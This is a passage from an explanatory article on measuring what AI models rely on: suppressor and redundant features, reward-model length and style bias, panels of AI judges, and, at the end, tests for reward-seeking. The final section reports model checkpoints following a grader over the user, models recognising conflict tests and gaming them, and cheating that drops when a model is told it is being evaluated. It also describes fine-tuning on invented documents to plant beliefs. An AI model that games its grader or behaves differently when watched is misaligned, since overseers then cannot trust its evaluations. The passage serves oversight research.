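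Measures of reliance all detect the suppressor. Suppose Z has variance 1, N has variance 9, and both have mean zero. The model initially makes no errors, but shuffling X₁ raises its mean squared error to 20, and shuffling X₂ raises it to 18. If Z = 1 and N = 3, the interventional Shapley values are 4 for X₁ and −3 for X₂. Dropping X₂ and refitting also increases the error, because the best linear prediction from X₁ alone leaves 90% of the variance of Z unexplained. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores algebraically for a similar classification problem and found that most of the popular methods they studied assign importance to the suppressor.

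### Should importance require association with the target?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard this as a failure of the methods. They propose that a method should have the *statistical association property*, meaning that it gives non-zero importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target. They argue that people who use importance scores to check models, make scientific discoveries or choose interventions all assume that an important feature is related to the target. A suppressor isn't, so if it is scored as important, a doctor might reject a good model and a researcher might spend years studying the wrong feature.

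At least one method passes the test here. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. X₁ gets 1 and X₂ gets 0, because the output is Z and Z is independent of N.

The criterion is a problem for an overseer because it describes only the data. Wilming and colleagues, who introduced it, define the acceptable features "based on the data alone" and distinguish them from the features that influence a model's decision, which include X₂. In the two-cue example, the proxy is associated with the correct answer whichever model is deployed, so the criterion always allows any score for it. The covariance method does worse. For Model P at *a* = 0.99, it gives 0.25 to the proxy and 0.245 to the intended cue, which Model P ignores. Although the method handles suppressors correctly, its scores would therefore reassure an overseer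 about a model that follows only the proxy.

The criterion also rules out features that are informative only in combination. Martin and Haufe (2026) concede in *cc-Shapley* that looking at features one at a time isn't enough. Their example, the product of two fair 0/1 variables, fails because each variable is informative alone, since learning that one of them is 1 raises the chance of a product of 1 from a quarter to a half. A valid example is the XOR of two fair coins. A method with the property must score both coins at zero, even for a model that computes the XOR using only the coins.

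Martin and Haufe propose a remedy for a related problem. In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Observational Shapley values link a large breakfast to a lower chance of diabetes, because the breakfast would explain a high reading without any disease. Martin and Haufe instead treat the known features as set by intervention, which gives the breakfast no importance. Their method requires a causal diagram of how the data arose. It also doesn't help distinguish between models, because its formula contains the target and not the model's output.

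*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) says that attribution methods by default explain the model, not the world. Chen and colleagues had made a similar distinction between "true to the model" and "true to the data" before Wilming and colleagues proposed their criterion. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that a developer who wants to prune unused inputs needs this information. Their stronger objection is that such a score doesn't explain *why* the model uses a feature. An overseer should take this objection seriously, but requiring a feature to be associated with the target doesn't explain why the model uses it either.

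### Changing an entry and changing the world

Haufe and colleagues also discuss a model that recovers the target by adding a suppressor to another feature. They say in one place that manipulating the suppressor makes the model less accurate, and in another that intervening on it wouldn't affect the output. Both statements are correct because they concern different interventions. Someone can change either the properties of an object or the values that a program receives, a distinction Janzing and colleagues had already made.

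Take the earlier patient, with Z = 1 and N = 3, and the model f = X₁ − X₂.

| Intervention | Z | N | X₁ | X₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Set the entry X₂ to 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Set the noise N to 0 in the world | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An *input-level* intervention edits one entry and leaves the rest unchanged. A *world-level* intervention instead changes the noise itself, so both entries change together and the model's subtraction cancels the change.

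The overseer is asking about a change that holds the intended cue, Z, constant, but editing X₂ changes the value of Z that the input implies. Z is not itself an input, so the model can only infer it from X₁ and X₂ together. A patient with Z = 4 and N = 0 would produce exactly the edited input (4, 0), and 4 is the right output for that patient. The world-level intervention therefore answers the overseer's question and shows that this model does not track N.

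The two kinds of test can disagree in either direction, as three models on the same data show. The first column of numbers is the input-level score used earlier, which is half the mean squared change in output under marginal replacement.

| Model | Score of the entry X₂ | Change in output if N rises by 1 in the world |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ − X₂ | 9 | 0 |
| X₁ | 0 | 1 |
| X₁ + X₂ | 9 | 2 |

The first and third models have the same score, though one removes the noise and the other doubles it. The second model doesn't use X₂, but its output rises with N because X₁ contains N. In the medical example, a model without access to the patient's sex would give higher readings to whichever sex had the higher normal level. The entry for sex would correctly be zero, which would hide this difference.

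The distinction doesn't matter for the two cues, as long as C and P have separate entries and changing P in the world affects only P's entry. The overseer must still change the proxy without changing the intended cue. For the model that uses only test results, fixing a bug would change both, so the overseer should instead alter the tests to let an incorrect program pass.

Input-level tests are still useful for finding out what happens when records are wrong. If someone enters the wrong sex for a patient, the first model subtracts the wrong baseline. Similarly, anyone who can tamper with X₂ without affecting N can make the suppressor model's output wrong. A suppressor is harmless only while its relation to the noise stays the same. If the model moved to a hospital whose equipment recorded X₂ as 2N, its output would be Z − N, which tracks the noise.

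Watermarked images raise this problem in practice. A classifier that has learned that watermarked images usually belong to one class is using a shortcut, and will do badly when the watermark disappears. But a watermark that reveals nothing about the class can also get a high importance score, because the model may subtract it to recover the image underneath. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a model that does this needn't become less accurate on images without watermarks, that "correcting" it may do more harm than good, and that attribution scores alone can't distinguish the two cases. A world-level test often can, by adding the watermark to images of each class and checking whether the predicted class shifts.

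### Three features that vote

Redundant features can make a harmful model look harmless, whereas a suppressor makes a harmless model look suspicious. Suppose three features always agree, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model outputs their majority value. Replacing one feature never changes the output, because the other two still form a majority. Each feature therefore has zero importance under marginal replacement, and also under conditional replacement and LOCO.

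| Features replaced | How the new values are drawn | Share of outputs that change |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | from its usual distribution | 0% |
| Any two | separately | 25% |
| Any two | together, so that they agree | 50% |
| All three | together or separately | 50% |

Interventional Shapley values do detect the dependence, but they don't show how many features have to change to alter the output. For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2. Revealing the first feature leaves the expected output at 1/2, since the other two still agree with each other and are equally likely to be 0 or 1. Revealing the second settles the majority and raises the expected output to 1, and revealing the third adds nothing. Each feature comes second in a third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is ⅓ × ½ = 1/6. The values are also 1/6 for a model that averages the three features,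 even though replacing one feature changes the average but not the majority.

In this example, the first feature has zero decorrelated LOCO even though the model depends on it, since f(1, 1, 0) = 1 and f(0, 1, 0) = 0. The measure is zero because it draws only the first feature independently, while the other two are still drawn as a pair and agree. This limits the claim that a feature with zero decorrelated LOCO has no influence, which Verdinelli and Wasserman's functional dependence axiom requires. If all three features were drawn independently, the other two would disagree half the time, the first would then decide the outcome, and its normalized importance would be 1/2.

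An overseer has reason to worry if one of the three is the intended cue and the other two are proxies. The model still gives the right answer when only one proxy conflicts with the cue, so testing the proxies one at a time detects neither. But when both conflict with the cue, the model follows the proxies. One warning sign is that the intended cue also scores zero. If every feature scores zero but the output still varies, some of the features must be redundant.

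Such a model is plausible. Raskutti and colleagues consider a random forest trained on two identical columns. The data favor neither column, so each tree splits on whichever one the software happens to pick, and different trees can use different columns. With three identical columns and equal numbers of trees using each, a vote among the trees is the majority model.

Philosophers of causation call this problem *overdetermination*. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. A natural test of whether something is a cause, which David Lewis made precise, is whether the effect would have happened without it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by this test neither throw caused it to break. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes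 that the term usually refers to causes that aren't necessary for the effects they contribute to.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies the bottle example to interpretability research on neural networks, where experimenters commonly switch off one component at a time. Mueller argues that this method systematically misses redundant components and may hide some kinds of feature more than others. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise warns that unchanged behavior after an intervention doesn't prove that a component had no role. Mueller adds that, as of 2024, nobody had found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components have the same effect, their contributions more often add up, which leaves each one detectable. Researchers had, however, found backup components, which take over when another component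 is switched off.

Mueller suggests switching components on as well as off. This works for the bottle, because when neither rock would otherwise have been thrown, throwing either one breaks it. Shuffling a column switches features both ways automatically, since it turns some zeros into ones and some ones into zeros. Both methods still miss the majority model, because changing a single vote makes no difference whether the features all start at 0 or all start at 1.

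Backup causes raise a slightly different problem, which philosophers call *preemption*. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes Alice, who is refused a loan because she is a woman, before anyone checks her credit. Her credit is bad, so a man with the same record would have failed the check and been refused too. Changing only her gender therefore doesn't change the refusal. The philosopher and computer scientist Joseph Halpern solves this by holding some of the circumstances fixed. If we hold fixed that Alice didn't fail a credit check, changing her gender gets her the loan. An overseer could also repeat the test on applicants with good credit. Neither approach works for the majority model if the other two features keep their actual values. The three features always agree, so at least two have to change together to change the output.

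Testing every group of proxies soon becomes impractical, since 20 proxies form about a million groups. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a group one component at a time, but in the majority example every score is zero at the first step, so the search has no basis for choosing a component. It seems better for the overseer to hold the intended cue fixed, set all the suspected proxies against it at once, and restore them one by one if the output changes. Further trials should set each proxy at random, in case the effects of two proxies cancel when both change. This takes far fewer runs than testing every group, though it can't rule out dependence on a proxy the overseer didn't suspect.

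### When the cue and the proxy never come apart

All these tests need inputs on which the cue C and the proxy P differ. Even if C and P are perfectly correlated in the training data, the overseer can still enter an input with C = 0 and P = 1. The problem is harder when C and P agree on every input that anyone can obtain or construct.

The overseer then sees only f(0, 0) and f(1, 1). If these differ, the model must depend on at least one of the two cues, and replacing both together measures how much it depends on the pair. How the dependence divides between them remains open. Let f(0, 0) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1, and call the two unseen outputs *s* = f(0, 1) and *t* = f(1, 0), where the first entry is C. On the input (1, 1), the interventional Shapley values are

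φ(P) = (1 + *s* − *t*)/4 and φ(C) = (1 − *s* + *t*)/4.

The two cues' shares always add up to 1/2. But *s* and *t* could each be anything from 0 to 1, so the proxy's share can range from 0, as in Model C, to 1/2, as in Model P. A model that outputs 1 only when both cues are 1 gives each cue 1/4, as does a model that outputs 1 when either cue is 1. More data of the same kind won't narrow the range. For a regression coefficient, which has no upper limit, Verdinelli and Wasserman note that any confidence interval for the decorrelated importance would be infinitely long.

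An overseer who can read the model's code, or find out how it represents the two cues internally, may be able to conclude more. Knowing which solutions the training method tends to produce also helps, but it supports only a guess about this model, not a measurement.

Sometimes nobody can recognize the inputs on which the cue and the proxy conflict. For the model that might report either whether code is correct or what the engineer would think, there may be many programs on which the two differ. But if no one can tell which programs those are, the overseer learns nothing by running the model on them. If the cue and the proxy agree everywhere, including in deployment, it makes no practical difference which one the model follows. The danger arises when they agree on every input the overseer can check but differ on some input the model later receives.

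### From reliance to a wrong goal

Haufe and colleagues describe a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using the attribute to predict job performance, or to remove the attribute's influence from another input, which would make its decisions fairer. Either use could produce a positive reliance score. To tell them apart, the overseer needs to know how the inputs arise and what the model does when the attribute changes in the world but the applicant's ability doesn't.

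If a feature has no association with the intended cue in the training data, the model can't have earned reward by using that feature alone as a proxy for the cue. High reliance on such a feature therefore suggests a suppressor or an accident of training. This makes the association criterion useful as a second check, after a model has been shown to rely on a feature. A positive association is less conclusive, because a feature can be informative and also help remove noise from another feature.

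Someone also has to decide which dependence is unwanted, because measurement can't settle that. Sometimes only part of the dependence on a feature is unwanted. The length of an answer, for example, may be partly a legitimate sign of quality.

Finally, a change in a model's output doesn't show that the model is pursuing a goal. A model may fail on an altered input because it can't process that input, like the agent that got stuck when researchers turned its view upside down. Evidence of a wrong goal requires tests that put the proxy in conflict with the intended goal, in which the model still performs competently and follows the proxy. The tests must also be varied enough to rule out other proxies that would produce the same behavior.

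## Reward models: measuring the effect of length, tone and other attributes

Some tasks, such as writing a helpful answer, have no automatic check, so developers often train a second model to do the grading. This *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, the reward. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled with the one that a person preferred. Training adjusts the rewards until the difference between them predicts the choice:

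P(response 1 preferred) = σ(R₁ − R₂),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that earn high rewards. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A reward model can learn a proxy during its own training, and the proxy can then distort the training of the language model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used a list, people had preferred the one with the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model can therefore predict some choices from formatting alone. If it does, adding a list raises the language model's reward whether or not the list helps. The same goes for length.

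Even a mild preference in the reward model can have a large effect on the language model. RLHF usually penalizes the language model, with weight β, for diverging from the original model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the best policy under this penalty is found by multiplying each response's original probability by exp(R/β), where R is its reward, and rescaling. If the reward model adds 1 point to any long response and β is 0.25, the odds of a long response go up by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If half the responses were long before training, 98% are long after it.

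### No column to shuffle

Length and tone are not separate entries in a reward model's input, so an overseer cannot measure their effect on the reward by shuffling a column. The overseer can change them only by writing a different text, which is a world-level intervention and may change other things too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, compare two ways of estimating an attribute's effect. Let W be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The naive estimate is the difference in average reward between the two groups:

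E[R ∣ W = 1] − E[R ∣ W = 0].

The naive estimate is the attribute's marginal association with the model's output, which can be large even for an attribute the model ignores. If Model P from the two-cue example were a reward model, the naive estimate for the intended cue would be 0.98 at *a* = 0.99. If the long responses in a dataset also have better grammar, the naive estimate for length includes the effect of grammar.

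The alternative is the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))].

Here X is the prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of the same response that differ only in the attribute. This is the attribute's causal effect on the reward. For Model P, the effect is 1 for the proxy and 0 for the intended cue, whatever the agreement rate. It also fits what people mean by length bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes length bias as high scores for long responses regardless of how helpful they are. A correlation between length and reward can't show that long responses score high regardless of helpfulness.

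Opposite effects can cancel in the ATE. Suppose a reward model adds a point for length when the user wants an explanation and subtracts a point when the user wants a yes or no. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the ATE of length is zero, even though the model relies on length for both. Reber and colleagues also compute separate averages for responses that originally had the attribute and those that didn't, and the two results can differ substantially.

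### Rewriting the rewrite

Nobody has both versions of a response, but a language model can write the missing one. The trouble is that language models tidy up as they go. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change one attribute and nothing else, it nearly always corrected typos as well. Their method, RATE, deals with this by rewriting twice:

1. Label each response in a dataset as having the attribute or lacking it.
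2. Ask a language model to flip the attribute and leave everything else alone.
3. Ask it to flip the attribute back in the rewritten text.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model, and subtract the reward of the version without the attribute from the reward of the version with it.
5. Average these differences over the dataset.

The comparison never includes the original response. One example is a film review full of typos, where the attribute is whether the text starts with a vowel.

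| Text | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero, because neither has typos.

The proof that this works in general needs two assumptions. Divide the text's other properties into those that rewriting never touches, Z (the topic, say), and those that it may alter, ξ (such as typos). The first assumption is that rewriting errors don't depend on direction, so that ξ after a rewrite has the same distribution whichever way the attribute was flipped. The second is additivity: for a given prompt, the reward is a sum A(W, Z) + B(ξ), so the reward model's response to typos doesn't depend on the attribute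 or the topic. The difference between the two rewrites is then

A(1, Z) − A(0, Z) + B(ξ₁) − B(ξ₂),

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are two draws from the same distribution. The B terms cancel on average and leave the effect of the attribute. The rewriter doesn't have to make the same error every time. It only has to be equally likely to make it in both directions.

### What RATE found

To test RATE on a case with a known answer, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel and left the other reviews unchanged. Typos should lower a reward model's score, but the first letter should have no effect. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of the effect of starting with a vowel became more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

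A second test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Length should hardly affect whether such a classifier rates a review as positive. The samples of reviews ranged from no correlation between length and positive sentiment to a perfect one. The naive estimate of length's effect rose with the correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downward, and RATE's estimate didn't drift.

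In both tests the correct estimate was about zero, so a method that always underestimated effects would also have passed. A third test partly addresses this problem by measuring the effect of helpfulness, which should raise a reward model's score. As the researchers made helpful responses more and more complex, the naive estimate kept rising while RATE's stayed roughly constant. The size of the true effect was unknown, so the test shows that RATE's estimate was stable but not that it was accurate.

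On real reward models, the naive estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than RATE's, and those for sentiment were smaller. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. They also compared a reward model with a newer one designed to fix several biases, including a preference for length. The improvement on length was smaller under RATE than it first appeared, and the newer model may have started to penalize complexity.

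If these estimates are right, long responses earn higher rewards mostly because of other attributes that tend to accompany length. So a language model couldn't gain much by padding its answers, though it could still gain by writing longer answers with more content.

### When the errors don't cancel

Rewriting errors can depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes an attribute. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had an AI judge rate ordinary one-step rewrites out of 10. Rewrites that added an attribute averaged 9.38, and rewrites that removed one averaged 7.97. This makes equal errors in both directions look less likely, but it doesn't prove that RATE's estimates are biased, because the judge rated quality, not stray changes.

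In one of Reber and colleagues' own samples, a rewrite meant to change the sentiment also made the response wrong. The original response listed what a degree in criminal justice enables a graduate to do. To make it negative, the rewriter changed "able" to "unable", which turned the list into nonsense. The second rewrite made it sensible again. The reward was 0.107 for the original, 0.039 for the first rewrite and 0.109 for the second. RATE counts the difference of 0.07 between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, but much of it may well be an effect of the error. Rewriting a second time can't correct for an error that the first rewrite introduces and the second removes.

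Sometimes the attribute barely applies to a response. For example, one response was a neutral question about whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size, and in two rewrites the clothes became "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading the rewrites, but acknowledge that judging a rewrite's quality is subjective.

Additivity can also fail. A reward model might score formal text higher but give the minimum score to anything with typos. Tone would then make no difference in a text full of typos, but RATE would still find an effect because it compares two versions without typos. When attributes interact, RATE measures the effect in texts as the rewriter would have written them, which may not be the texts the overseer cares about.

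Length is especially hard to isolate because a rewriter can't add 100 words without changing something else. The added words might be repetition, examples, caveats or new facts, and a reward model may score each of these differently. The meaning of "the effect of length" therefore depends partly on the rewriter's instructions.

Some methods reduce these problems. *BiasReducer* (2026), which combines rewrites with natural differences between responses, learns a separate quantity for changes that different rewrites have in common, to keep them separate from the attribute. Some attributes can be tested without rewriting the response. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only the race or gender mentioned in the prompt and kept the response identical. The reward model gave systematically higher rewards to the same response when the prompt was about someone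 white or male. The response can't explain that difference, but this method works only for attributes of the prompt.

### How much should length count?

Even if an overseer has a good estimate of the effect of length, the right value isn't necessarily zero. A reward model that ignored everything correlated with length would be bad at judging explanations. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates a response's desirability from its "information mass", since a longer answer may contain more information. Lamparth and colleagues likewise call length partially informative about quality.

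Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoid this problem by holding correctness fixed. For grade-school math problems, they had a language model write a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words when concise and 477 when wordy. A reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy.

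None of the five reward models did. An older one usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several of the newest had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. For these newer models, this is a conflict test between correctness and brevity.

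The two studies tested different reward models and different kinds of lengthening, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that length bias is mainly an artifact. Nearly tripling the length of a math solution without improving it is close to pure padding. RATE's estimates were also smaller than the naive ones, but not necessarily zero.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead asked people what they preferred. They used RATE's double rewriting to exaggerate one attribute at a time, then showed 100 pairs per attribute to human judges. The models they tested, both reward models and language models acting as judges, preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time. That sounds like a severe bias, but people liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. With vague answers and with jargon, they disagreed on more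 than half. Both results show reliance, and only the comparison with people shows which reliance is excessive. (Human preferences can be mistaken too, of course. People may enjoy a list that makes an answer worse.)

### Regression and reconstruction

Rewriting is expensive and imperfect, so some researchers try to learn what a reward model rewards from responses that already exist. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, took 160,800 pairs of responses and had GPT-4 label each one for 19 attributes. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the training was meant to instill, and the other 17 were "spoilers" such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted a regression:

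R = α + β₁W₁ + β₂W₂ + … + noise,

with a separate α for each prompt. They call each coefficient β a *feature imprint*. Harmlessness had an imprint of 2.09, on a scale where rewards ran from −8.5 to 6.2. In an earlier version of the reward model, which hadn't yet trained on these pairs, it was −0.85. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

A feature imprint measures how strongly an attribute is associated with the model's output, given the prompt and the other labelled attributes, assuming that their effects are additive. This improves on the naive estimate but doesn't correct for unlabelled attributes. In the film-review test, the regression would wrongly attribute the effect of typos to the first letter unless typos were labelled.

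It also fails when two attributes nearly always occur together. Following standard practice, Revel and colleagues drop any attribute if the others predict more than 80% of its variance. In the two-cue example at *a* = 0.99, each cue predicts 96% of the other's variance, so the analyst has to drop one. If the analyst drops the proxy, the intended cue gets an imprint of 0.98 in Model P, even though Model P ignores that cue. Keeping both would give the right values, 1 for the proxy and 0 for the intended cue, but the estimates would depend on the 1% of cases in which the cues differ.

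Revel and colleagues rewrote 1% of the pairs, changing the style but keeping the meaning. The reward model agreed with the human choices in 74% of pairs before the rewrites and 71% after. When the preferred response became less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would switch to the other response rose by 13%. This is closer to a causal estimate, though with single rewrites, other attributes may have changed along with the tone.

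*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model's responses and doesn't need access to the reward model. It collects responses to the same prompts from before and after RLHF and trains a new network to pick out the one written after. The network's score for a response estimates how much likelier RLHF made that response, on a log scale and up to a constant for each prompt. If RLHF worked as the formula for the best policy describes, this score reconstructs the reward.

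The method uses a *sparse autoencoder* to find what the reconstructed reward depends on. This network re-expresses another network's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, and the reward becomes a sum of contributions, one per feature. The method flags a feature if its average contribution on known examples of reward hacking is more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution. The reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the real ones, and the flagged features identified hacked outputs with over 90% precision.

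This combines two notions of importance. The scorecard measures functional dependence within the reconstruction, since turning off a feature removes its contribution. But the reconstruction itself is based on association, because the network learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of responses. If length and thoroughness always increased together under RLHF, a reward for either one would explain the change equally well. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many reward functions fit the same behavior, and say they need only one that explains the shift. That may be enough to detect known kinds of hacking, but when two attributes always change together, it doesn't show which one the original reward model relied on.

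### Panels of AI judges

Developers also use language models directly as judges and often combine several, hoping that their errors will average out. This fails if the judges share a bias. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal the problem. In their simplest model, the scores of all the judges on one item form a vector

x = uq + vc,

where q is the item's quality, c is a nuisance such as length, and u and v describe how strongly each judge reacts to them. If q and c are independent, follow the same bell curve, and move the scores by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, rotating u and v together leaves the distribution of scores exactly as it was. An analyst with unlimited data still couldn't tell which direction was quality.

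Interventions supply the missing information. If someone reformats an answer without changing its quality, the term uq stays the same, so subtracting the scores before the edit from those after it leaves only the nuisance and random noise. Shin and Sala use these differences to find the directions in which the judges' scores change after such edits, then give those directions less weight. On 12 datasets, this cut the average error by up to 26.8% compared with earlier ways of combining judges, and raised accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points. It wasn't the best method on every dataset, and the judges were fairly small open models.

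The approach depends on edits that preserve quality. Shin and Sala show that the error in the estimated directions stays small only if sampling error and flaws in the edits are small compared with the judges' reaction to the nuisance. If "make this more concise" also removes useful detail, the method will treat sensitivity to detail as a bias and suppress it.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) includes the same requirement in its definition of bias, under which an unbiased judge gives the same score, on average, when an edit preserves the content. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) finds a direction in the judges' internal activity that corresponds to length. Removing it changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection.

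### Fixing length can make something else worse

Lamparth and colleagues warn that correcting a bias found in an audit may push the language model toward another proxy, an effect they call *reward bias substitution*. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a current reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token (a word or piece of a word). With the largest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage. The same training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged.

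A likely mechanism is that penalizing length discourages hedges like "I'm not entirely sure", which add words and which reward models already score lower. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer came with an expression of doubt. A shorter, more confident answer therefore gains reward for both its length and its confidence. Trivia accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers can leave out reasoning that would have helped.

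Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed for the corrected reward model on a fixed set of audit responses can reliably detect this, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response. They construct four cases with the same audit data, reward model and correction, which differ only in the starting language model. In the first case the correction succeeds, in the second it succeeds but strengthens another bias, in the third it shifts the problem to another proxy and gains nothing, and in the fourth it overcorrects. The audit scores are identical in all four. This resembles the earlier problem of models that agree on the training data but differ on unseen inputs, except that here the unseen inputs are the responses that the language model will learn to write.

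One published correction for length estimates how reward rises with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. On a set of everyday prompts, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But a language model can change only its response, not the prompt, so the correlation that matters is the one among responses to the same prompt. When Lamparth and colleagues measured correlations within prompts, four of the five corrected reward models tended to give higher rewards to shorter responses, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

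RATE can show that a reward model relies on length, but Reber and colleagues note that it isn't clear how this will affect a language model trained on the reward. The effect also depends on which attributes the language model can easily change, and on what changes along with them. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training one language model with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, or at least using each reward to pick the best of many responses. They then recommend comparing the results for quality and for other biases, including length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence of this kind to show that it had removed a bias without introducing another.

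## Beliefs about the grader, and the reasons a model gives

An overseer can change the length or tone of a response by rewriting it, but some proxies aren't in the text. A language model in training can learn to figure out what the grader rewards and do that, a strategy that works for almost any task. The intended cue is then what users or developers want, and the proxy is what the model believes its grader rewards.

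*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*, and uses "grader" broadly to include an evaluation or a monitor that watches the model in use. A reward-seeker has a concept of a grader and would behave differently if it came to believe that the grader rewarded something else. High reward alone doesn't make a model a reward-seeker. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go in circles hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a grader. The tendency can also depend on the setting, so a model might think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary chat.

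### Why ordinary tests can't separate the two

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker gives the same outputs as a model whose only goal is to do what they want. This is the two-cue example at *a* = 1, but it is harder to fix. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels helped because running to the right no longer earned the reward there. That remedy fails against a reward-seeker because the grader decides the reward in any situation the developers add, so a model that predicts the grader correctly never loses reward by following it. If the grader makes mistakes in the new situations, the reward-seeker earns more reward than the model the developers wanted.

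A simple conflict test states in the prompt both what the user wants and what the grader rewards, and makes the two differ. Højmark and colleagues tried this on checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are versions saved partway through training. In one example, the user asked for an odd number, but a block of metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint followed the grader instead of the user.

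That result is informative, but the opposite result wouldn't have been, because in other transcripts models recognized the conflict as a test, reasoned that the testers would reward siding with the user, and did so. A reward-seeking model can therefore pass the test. The prompt changes what the model reads about one grader, but the model responds to another that it infers is behind the test.

Newer models may be more sensitive to such cues. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models in a coding environment built to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

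Another weakness of prompts is that the model may not believe them. To describe a case where graders and developers want different things, the experimenter has to make things up, such as a strict policy on quotation marks from OpenAI's leadership.

### Changing the belief

Højmark and colleagues instead change what the model believes before the test begins. They use synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model further on invented documents written as though some claim were true. The procedure is as follows:

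1. Choose a feature of code on which neither option is better. One example is whether a Python program builds a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop.
2. Describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another in which these preferences are swapped.
3. Have a language model extract facts from the descriptions and expand them into memos, news articles, academic papers and so on. Each party's preference gets about 4,600 documents.
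4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the documents from one world, and a second copy on the documents from the other.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and record how often each uses comprehensions.
6. Subtract one rate from the other.

If R is the rate of comprehensions, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

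A positive gap means the model favors what the grader prefers. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how AI models behave, because a model could otherwise imitate the behavior it had read about. The researchers repeated the procedure with two other features, quotation mark style and error handling. They also replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional European law, a control that should matter little to a coding model.

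This is reliance as defined for the two cues, except that the intervention changes a belief. The belief is not an entry in the input, so the intervention has to change it through training.

### Why the test needs a second authority

Changing a model's belief about the grader can also change its beliefs about other parties, even if everything else is left alone, because a model can infer one party's wishes from another's. If it learns that the grader rewards comprehensions, it may reasonably conclude that users like them too, and write them to please the users. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*.

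Some simple algebra shows the damage. Let G be 1 if the model believes the grader prefers comprehensions and 0 if it believes the grader prefers loops, and let D be the same for the developers. Suppose the rate of comprehensions is

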